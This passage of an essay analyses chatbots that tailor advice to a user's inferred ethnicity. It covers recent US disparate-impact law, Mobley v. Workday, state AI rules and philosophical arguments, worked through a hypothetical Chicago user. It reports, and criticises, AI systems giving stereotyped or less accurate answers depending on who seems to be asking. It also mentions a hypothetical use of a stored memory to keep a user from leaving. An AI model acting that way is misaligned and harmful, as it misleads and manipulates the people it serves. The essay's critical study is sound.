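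| Statute | What agencies have done | Status in early December 2026 | Can private plaintiffs still claim disparate impact? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title VI (federally funded programmes) | The Justice, Transportation and Education departments dropped disparate impact | Final | No, and they couldn't before |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The consumer finance bureau removed the "effects test" from its rule | Effective 21 July 2026 | Disputed |
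| Fair Housing Act | The housing department proposed repealing its rule | Apparently still a proposal | Yes |
| Title VII (employment) | The employment commission plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines | Apparently not yet final | Yes |

The changes under Title VI matter most, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue under its disparate-impact rules, which left enforcement to agencies. The Justice Department published its repeal of its rules in December 2025 without asking for public comments, as Harvard EELP explains. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). If a university's chatbot gave Black students worse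 course advice without anyone intending it, there would now be little anyone could do under Title VI.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before it changed its credit discrimination rule, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability", as quoted in KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*. The ban on disparate treatment remains. The bureau's best argument is that the Act lacks the kind of phrase the Supreme Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. That case turned to wording in the Fair Housing Act about making homes "otherwise" unavailable, which describes a result. Against this, NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* points to 50 years of consistent practice by Congress,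 courts and regulators, including an effects test that first appeared in the rule in 1977.

Courts don't have to accept either reading, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency. This weakens both the bureau's new rule and its old one, since both are agency interpretations. Ngozi could still bring a disparate-impact claim over credit cards, but she'd first have to persuade a court that the statute allows such claims.

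Disparate-impact claims are more secure in housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed in January to remove its 2013 regulations on discriminatory effects. This would leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). But the Supreme Court based its 2015 ruling allowing these claims on the Fair Housing Act itself, so repealing the regulations wouldn't overturn it.

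### The constitutional argument

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into the employment discrimination statute, so the administration has argued against it on constitutional grounds. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission applied them. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered that they were not.

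Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office thinks disparate impact should cover only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would let an employer defend a practice by showing only that it was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed. On this reading, a chatbot company whose model had learned a bias from web text would nearly always win, because predicting what users will click is a rational business purpose and nobody intended the bias.

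The office's main concern is that employers might make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. The city of New Haven did this when it threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination. A chatbot company could make a similar mistake by estimating each user's race and adjusting the lists until the percentages matched.

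But the company could also stop the ranking from depending on names and dialect, which doesn't require treating anyone differently by race. It would need data on race to find the problem, but not to choose anyone's answer. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues for keeping impact claims because automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. If nobody can explain a decision, it is nearly impossible to prove what anyone intended by it. For chatbots, I find this argument more persuasive than the office's concern, because their makers can usually fix the bias without sorting users by race.

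The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges. The EEOC has since moved further from disparate impact. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also plans to withdraw the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to Ogletree, a government agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Statisticians and judges could still use the four-fifths ratio even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

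### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit over hiring software shows how much of disparate-impact law survives the order. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) separated Mobley's claims about effects from those about intent. Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly infer his race from his résumé, which listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, holding that Workday's alleged knowledge of its tools' effects wasn't enough. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed because of the number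 and timing of the rejections and his allegations about biased training data.

Workday had argued that it only sold software and that employers made the decisions. Lin replied that an employer's agent can be liable under Title VII if the employer has handed over a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted such an agent with the maker of a spreadsheet, who has no part in the decision when an employer uses the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants. A chatbot that screened Ngozi's job application would be closer to Workday's tools than to the spreadsheet.

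The executive order came nine months later and didn't end the case. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a group action. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Ngozi couldn't count on the EEOC's support today.

Less than two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, Lin also let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so applicants who live elsewhere can rely on that law. Many chatbot companies are based in California too, so a job applicant in Chicago might be able to use California law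 against one whose chatbot screens applicants.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups, including Black applicants (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday replied in November, mostly with arguments about evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

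That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most people who join such a lawsuit were turned down, whatever software the employer used. The relevant measure is each group's success rate among everyone who applied. Lin will hear both sides in March 2027. Ngozi would face the same problem with credit cards, because only the chatbot company has records of what it recommended to all its users. She might also have lost only a few dollars a month, which is rarely worth a lawsuit unless many users can sue together or a regulator takes the case.

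### What the states still cover

The Illinois Human Rights Act is the most relevant state law for Ngozi in Chicago. Since January 2026, it has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one, regardless of the employer's intent. The rule covers employment decisions such as recruitment and promotion, so it would apply to a company that used a chatbot to rank her job application, but not to a chatbot that recommended credit cards or told her to listen to her parents.

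California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, also cover discriminatory effects. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait, which would include many names and some dialects. The state's housing law allows disparate-impact claims too. But the Unruh Act, which Samantha Liapes used against Facebook, generally requires proof of intent, so it would be less useful against a bias that nobody had noticed.

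New Jersey has the broadest rules of the four states. In December 2025, its civil rights division adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in employment, housing, lending, contracting and places open to the public. Under state guidance from earlier that year, a company can be liable for an algorithm's effects even if another firm built the algorithm. New Jersey's courts have held that a "place" of public accommodation needn't be a physical site. If Ngozi lived in Newark, she would have a plausible claim over a badly ranked list of credit cards, and perhaps over a general chatbot that consistently gave worse answers to Black users.

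Colorado's law is the least settled. Its AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact, in important decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 while they argued over narrower versions. Even the original text would have done little for Ngozi, because it exempted general chatbots whose usage policies prohibited discriminatory content, unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision, and only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

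Other states are adding rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming AI. NFHA (2026), a fair housing group, reports that in September fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare.

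Trump's April 2025 order also asked the Attorney General to look for ways federal law might override state laws on disparate impact, as the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A second Trump order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name.

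An executive order can't repeal a state law. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act also expressly allow state laws that give people more protection, unless those laws require something the federal statute forbids. A bigger threat to state disparate-impact laws is the constitutional argument that liability for effects alone pushes companies into racial discrimination. If the Supreme Court ever accepted that argument, the state laws could be struck down along with the federal ones.

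### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed an order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it criticizes an image generator that changed the race of popes and America's founders.

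That complaint is about the people a model depicts, whereas implicit personalization depends on who is asking. The order could still apply to some implicit personalization. Suppose an agency bought a careers chatbot whose developer had instructed it to stress family duty to users with Nigerian names. That instruction would be a deliberate value judgement, arguably an ideological one, and it would be hidden from the users. The requirement of truthfulness would also be relevant if the chatbot gave Emma salary facts that it left out for those users.

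The order applies much less to a bias that a model learned by accident, because its neutrality rule covers only what developers do intentionally. It might even discourage some companies from correcting such a bias, if they feared that officials would treat any change made for racial fairness as ideological. A company could reasonably answer that making a credit card list independent of the user's race adds no ideology to it. The order also gives users no right to sue, and it doesn't cover the chatbot on Ngozi's own phone unless the developer chooses to use the same model there as in the government version.

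## A question about family and duty: the ethical arguments for and against

The laws described so far would rarely settle what a chatbot should tell Ngozi about a job abroad. A company can act lawfully and still wrong her, depending on what the chatbot writes.

### Three replies

Suppose Ngozi writes that she has a job offer from Toronto, that her parents don't want her to go, and that she can't decide. Here are three possible replies.

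| Reply | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | It's your career and your decision. Compare the salary, the cost of living and your prospects. If the numbers work, take the job and tell your parents kindly but firmly. They'll probably come round. |
| Family-first | Your parents' blessing matters, so don't accept until you've talked it through with them. Ask an uncle or aunt they respect to help. If they still object, look for something similar closer to home. |
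| Asking | What worries your parents, and how much do you want their view to count? Meanwhile, find out whether you could start later, and compare the salary with the cost of living in Toronto. |

Only the family-first reply depends on the chatbot's guess about Ngozi's background, which it based on her name, phrasing and cooking. The chatbot could send the other two replies to Emma unchanged.

### The case for adjusting

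The first sentence of the standard reply puts the individual's choice above the family's wishes, though the reply may look neutral because everyone gets it. Default answers often reflect such views. Models' answers to values surveys tend to lean Western when nobody names a country. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) also mentions an OpenAI system that favoured Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

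This is a good objection to the standard reply, but it does little to support the family-first one. If the default favours one culture's values, replacing them with a guess at another culture's values may suit Ngozi no better. The company could improve the default for everyone, for example by dropping "It's your career and your decision". Every reply reflects some values, since even opening with the salary gives money some prominence, but some replies assume much less than others.

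Defenders of adjustment can also point out that good advisers attend to context. A careers adviser who knew Ngozi well wouldn't give her the same speech as every other client. But human advisers learn most of that context by listening, and they can see when a client winces. According to Kirk and colleagues, people who state their preferences take an active part in the personalization and reflect on what they want, whereas people whose preferences are inferred remain passive. Kirk and colleagues don't assume that people would endorse the results on reflection, particularly when a system relies on inferences.

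Ngozi's message already contains the most useful context. Her parents object, and this troubles her enough to mention it. That is a reason to discuss her parents, and it would be the same if Emma had written the message.

Poor defaults also burden some people more than others. The standard reply isn't much use to someone who sends money home every month, or whose parents would expect an uncle to be part of the conversation. That person has to explain family circumstances that people who fit the default never have to explain. Kirk and colleagues warn that minorities may have to do more to adapt a system to their needs. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, Black respondents were nearly twice as likely as White respondents to count cultural diversity among the benefits of personalization.

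So there is a strong case for a chatbot that can use information about how families differ to raise possibilities its default answer would leave out. However, that information doesn't show which kind of family Ngozi has.

### Treating Ngozi as an individual

A common complaint about stereotyping is that it fails to treat people as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this duty doesn't forbid generalizing. It requires respect for people as individuals, which he explains in terms of their autonomy. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes a later version of his account, which sets two conditions for judging someone:

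1. Give reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her own life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
2. If the judgment is about her choices, don't make it in a way that disparages her capacity to choose for herself.

The family-first reply fails the first condition. Ngozi presumably applied for the job, and she is considering it despite her parents' objections. Both facts are better evidence about her than a recipe is, yet the chatbot gives more weight to the recipe. It is less clear whether the reply fails the second condition. Beeghly argues that merely expecting someone to follow a pattern doesn't disparage her autonomy, because the expectation leaves room for her to do otherwise. The reply would fail if it treated her obedience as a settled fact about Nigerians.

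The standard reply doesn't do well on the first condition either, because it dismisses a worry that Ngozi raised herself. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson argues that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen offers a different test, which Beeghly also discusses. To treat someone as an individual is to use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. Whether information is reasonably available depends on how hard it is to get. A chatbot can find out what Ngozi values by asking one question, so there is little justification for it to rely on a statistic.

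Under Lippert-Rasmussen's test, a chatbot company that has years of Ngozi's messages would treat her more as an individual by searching all of them for signs of how she feels about her parents than by guessing from her name. But the search would invade her privacy far more. Asking her avoids this conflict because she decides what to reveal.

Beeghly doubts that failing to treat people as individuals can explain what is wrong with stereotyping in general. A lost child who runs to someone in a shop uniform does nothing wrong by judging a stranger by apparent group membership. A man on a bus who sees gay rights protesters and silently thinks of them as degenerates does wrong them, even though he may have no way of learning anything about them as individuals and so can satisfy both Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's tests. Beeghly concludes that the complaint about not treating people as individuals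 covers only some cases and always depends on a further wrong, such as disrespect or harm.

This helps to explain why the same guess can be harmless in a dinner suggestion but objectionable in the advice about the job. If the chatbot suggests egusi soup because of Ngozi's name, it may have judged her by her group, but it is hard to find any further wrong. The family-first reply could lead her to give up a career she wants.

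The chatbot's answer may wrong Ngozi even if she turns the job down for good reasons of her own. In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, the philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can deny people the freedom to make decisions without having to consider other people's assumptions about traits such as their race. If Ngozi sees what the chatbot has assumed, she has to think about whether she is being a good Nigerian daughter as well as about Toronto, while Emma only has to think about Toronto.

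### Information that travels too far

Ngozi told the chatbot about the jollof rice when she wanted a dinner idea. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy in Context* (2010), gives a reason to object when the chatbot uses that information for career advice. Her theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. She judges a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient tells a doctor about an illness on the understanding that the doctor will use the information for treatment, so passing it to an employer breaks those terms.

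In Ngozi's case the sender and the recipient stay the same, since she is talking to one chatbot all evening, but the kind of information and its purpose change. She offered a detail about cooking, and the system has turned it into a claim about her values. She offered it to get a recipe, and the system is using it to answer a question about family and duty.

Wang and colleagues found an example among their participants' saved ChatGPT memories: "Plans to investigate Claude as an alternative AI." ChatGPT could reasonably use this memory to help the person compare products, but the person would probably object if OpenAI used it to stop them leaving.

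The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to doctors, because people have had centuries to form expectations about medical secrets but only a few years to form any about chatbots. A single conversation with a chatbot can also cover cooking, careers and money, and some users want it to use what they said about one topic when it answers questions about another. Ngozi might be annoyed if she told the chatbot in the afternoon that her father was ill and it ignored this in the evening.

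In *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025), Severin Engelmann and Nissenbaum dispute the idea that AI can infer everything from everything, which would make categories of data pointless. They argue that this idea relies on exaggerated claims about AI's abilities. Developers often force a complicated concept to fit whatever data they have, even if the data provide little evidence of it. "Puts family first" is such a concept, and recipes are poor evidence for it.

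Wachter and her Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt turned a similar concern into a legal proposal in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). It would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain:

1. why it is acceptable to draw the inference from these data;
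2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for this purpose;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. The company would struggle to justify the family-first reply under the third heading, because its cues may be wrong about half the time and people from the same country disagree widely about family duty. Under the second heading, it would have to explain why the average Nigerian's values are relevant to Ngozi's decision when she can state her own.

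The proposal has two gaps here. Wachter and Mittelstadt were thinking mainly of decisions that organisations make about people, such as whether to lend them money, whereas Ngozi makes this decision herself. A company also can't easily justify or disclose a guess that exists only while the model is writing, though it could justify or abandon a general practice, such as letting names influence personal advice.

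### When a daughter disagrees

Even if the chatbot is right about Ngozi's background and most people in her community would tell her to stay, the family-first reply could still be unfair to her if she disagrees with them.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in a 1997 essay, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, about governments that give minority cultures special rights or exemptions. She argued that many cultural norms concern the home and family, where men usually have more power than women and girls, so protecting those norms can strengthen men's power. The people who speak for a group also tend to be older men, so Okin wanted governments to consult its less powerful members, particularly younger women.

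A chatbot learns about Nigerian values largely from whoever has written most about them, rather than by consulting elders. If that material favours parents, the chatbot's answers support Ngozi's parents in an argument she is already having. Okin's main examples, such as forced marriage and polygamy, were far more serious than Ngozi's case. Her parents may just be worried about her living alone, and a son could face the same pressure.

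Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher who defends minority rights, largely agreed with Okin about such pressure. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he had argued that people need a secure culture because it gives them meaningful options. He therefore supports protecting a minority from decisions by the wider society, but opposes helping the group restrict its own members. In his reply to Okin, he accepted that restrictions within the family count too, and described feminism and multiculturalism as allies.

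His distinction works well for chatbots. A chatbot gives Ngozi more options if it can speak Igbo or suggest a respectful way to raise the subject with her parents, but it helps restrict her if it tells her to wait for their blessing.

Another of Okin's critics, Bhikhu Parekh, objected that when minority women value their traditions, outsiders shouldn't dismiss them as victims of false consciousness. This counts against the standard reply, because if Ngozi believes that her parents deserve a real say, advising her to be "kind but firm" treats her belief as an obstacle.

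Her past behaviour may not reveal which of these women she is. Cesarano (2026) discusses "patriarchal bargains", in which a woman knowingly complies with an oppressive norm because compliance is prudent. If Ngozi has followed her parents' wishes before, she may have agreed with them, or she may have needed their help with the rent. If she needed the help, a system that stored "defers to parents" would record the bargain as if it were her opinion.

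### Stereotyped or overlooked

Wang and colleagues argue that minority users face a double bind. They risk being stereotyped if they turn personalization on, but get generic answers designed for somebody else if they turn it off. The philosopher Beeghly co-wrote the study, which takes the idea of a double bind from another philosopher, Hirji (2021), in *Oppressive Double Binds*.

Hirji's first example is a junior professor, the only woman and the only person of colour in her philosophy department. Students from underrepresented groups keep asking her for support. If she helps them, her research suffers, and she may never get a permanent post. If she refuses, she helps maintain a profession in which people like her are rare.

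Hirji means something narrower than a choice with drawbacks on both sides. A white male politician who would lose votes by defending asylum seekers has to choose between his career and a good cause, but losing votes doesn't make him an instrument of his own oppression. The professor's career is part of the cause, because her success would make the profession less exclusive, so whatever she does sets back the interest she is trying to protect. Compromising by mentoring only a few students leaves her in the same position.

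The personalization setting fits this account only loosely, because one person's choice of setting does little to keep a system in place. However, if many dissatisfied users turned personalization off, the company might conclude that they didn't want answers that suited them. The choice looks unfair even without Hirji's full theory, since Emma can turn personalization off and keep a default made for people like her.

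*An Existentialist Objection to Sukaina Hirji on Oppressive Double Binds* argues that what Hirji asks of people in a double bind ties members of oppressed groups to a moral cause because of who they are. Ngozi might share that complaint, since she wants advice about Toronto and may not want to improve how chatbots treat Nigerians.

Three remedies could help her, to different degrees.

An on/off setting doesn't solve the problem, because having only those two options creates it. More detailed settings would be better. With them, Ngozi could let the chatbot use her background for questions about food but not about work, if she knew the settings existed and took the time to change them. Companies also can't tell from people's settings whether the system serves those people well. For example, Black and White respondents in the survey chose to enable personalization at similar rates, despite their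 different worries.

Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. If the family-first reply began "I'm assuming you come from a Nigerian family", Ngozi could correct it or ask for a different answer, though she might also find the statement insulting. Models' explanations of what influenced their answers are unreliable, so the disclosure would have to come from software that records, for example, which stored notes the model received. Those records would show a saved label for the user's identity, but not a guess the model made while answering.

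Asking first helps more, because it gives Ngozi a third option. But the chatbot has to ask everyone whose parents object. If it asked only users with Nigerian names how much their parents' wishes mattered, the question would rest on a stereotype. Asking also can't make up for what the chatbot doesn't know. If Ngozi answers that her parents' blessing matters a great deal, and the chatbot can only suggest a heart-to-heart over coffee, its advice still doesn't address her situation.

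Wang and colleagues therefore propose making default answers less Western, so that majority users also get some advice that doesn't fit them. Emma might then read a sentence about asking an uncle to mediate and skip it, which is a minor inconvenience. Together with the question, less Western defaults would remove most of the double bind in this case.

### Tone, examples, advice, facts and moral judgment

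The arguments above don't apply equally to everything a chatbot might change because of a guess about Ngozi's background.

| What changes | What Ngozi might see | Best reason to adjust | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | More formal wording about her parents | She may find it more natural | It can turn into caricature |
| Examples | A suggestion that an uncle could mediate | Defaults leave such options out | She may get only stereotyped examples |
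| Advice | "Don't accept until they agree" | Good advisers consider the person | It replaces her priorities with a group's |
| Facts | No comparison of salaries | None based on ethnicity | She can't decide well without them |
| Moral judgment | "You owe this to your parents" | No moral view is culturally neutral | It gives her heavier duties than Emma |

A wrong guess about tone does little harm, and Ngozi can see it and ask the chatbot to stop. The duty to treat people as individuals matters somewhat here, for instance if the chatbot starts copying her Nigerian idioms, but hardly at all if it only makes a sentence slightly more formal. When the chatbot chooses examples, the problem is what it leaves out. It can avoid this by mentioning the uncle alongside other ideas for everyone.

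Most of the objections apply together when the chatbot gives advice. It relies on weak evidence and uses information Ngozi gave for another purpose, and its advice may favor her family over her.

The facts in an answer should depend on the question and the circumstances, such as which country's employment law applies, and not on who seems to be asking. Jin and colleagues tested how well models do this by telling them that a user believed something true or false, such as that the Earth is round or flat, and then asking about another topic, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered about 89% of the questions correctly for users with true beliefs, and about 7 percentage points fewer for users with false ones. The model is old and the beliefs were stated rather than inferred, but the experiment shows how adapting to a person can make answers less accurate. Leaving out Ngozi's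 salary comparison would be a subtler version of the same fault, since every remaining sentence could be true.

Even if right and wrong depend on a person's culture, that wouldn't justify the family-first reply. The chatbot would still have to know which culture's norms apply to a woman with Nigerian parents who lives in Dublin, and it can't tell that from her ancestry. Her circumstances might matter more. If her parents depend on her income, she may well have a stronger reason to stay, but so would Emma if her parents depended on hers.

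### Two proposals for drawing the line

Jin and colleagues propose a way for developers to decide when implicit personalization is acceptable. They compare a personalized reply with the reply a user would otherwise get, and ask three questions, each inspired by a school of moral philosophy:

1. Consequences: does the personalized reply do more good? Developers should consider other people as well as the user, and long-term as well as immediate effects.
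2. Law: does using this background for this purpose break any rule, for example on privacy or discrimination? If the system stores the guess, developers should also consider later uses and who else could see it.
3. Agreement: do people accept the practice after wide discussion, and has the company informed users and asked for their consent?

Developers then test the model and try to correct it if it personalizes when it shouldn't or fails to personalize when it should.

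The family-first reply would probably fail under this framework because it helps some users and harms others in unknown proportions, raises legal doubts in Dublin though few in Chicago, and nobody has asked Ngozi for consent. But the framework doesn't explain what to do when the answers conflict, for instance if most users like a practice that harms a few.

The questions also leave out much of the philosophy behind them. The second represents deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but it is only about the law. A lawful reply can still be disrespectful, so Eidelson's concern has no clear place among the three questions. The third represents contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. That standard would protect a daughter who disagrees with her community, but in a community-wide discussion the other members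 might outvote her.

To stop unwanted personalization, Jin and colleagues mention rewriting users' messages in a default style or hiding signs of their identity. That would prevent the guess but bring back the double bind, because Ngozi would then get the standard reply. The framework compares replies with and without the guess, so it can overlook the option of asking her.

Kirk and colleagues propose that society limit personalization at three levels, with no lower level overriding a higher one. At the top, the law forbids some content, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide, even if a user wants it. Next, each company sets its own limits on lawful but harmful or contested uses, so one might allow a chatbot with far-right views and another might not. Within those limits, users can adapt the chatbot as they like, for example by changing its style or reading level.

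This is clearer about who decides, and it lets Ngozi request the family-first reply. It works less well when she hasn't requested anything. Kirk and colleagues list "essentialism and profiling" among the risks of personalization, including systems categorising people without their consent, but their levels mainly sort the content that a model may produce. "Talk it through with your parents" is lawful, harmless in itself and acceptable under almost any company policy, so it passes at every level even when the chatbot wrote it because of Ngozi's name.

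A company could fill this gap with a rule about evidence. At the second level, advice and moral judgments would change only in response to what users have said about their values, while weaker cues could affect tone or examples. The family-first reply would then be acceptable if Ngozi had written that she wouldn't leave without her parents' blessing, but not if the chatbot had inferred that from her cooking.

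The rule would still depend on companies to adopt and follow it, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that profit is among the motives that shape the limits companies set. An earlier version of their paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), lists enforcement among the remaining problems.
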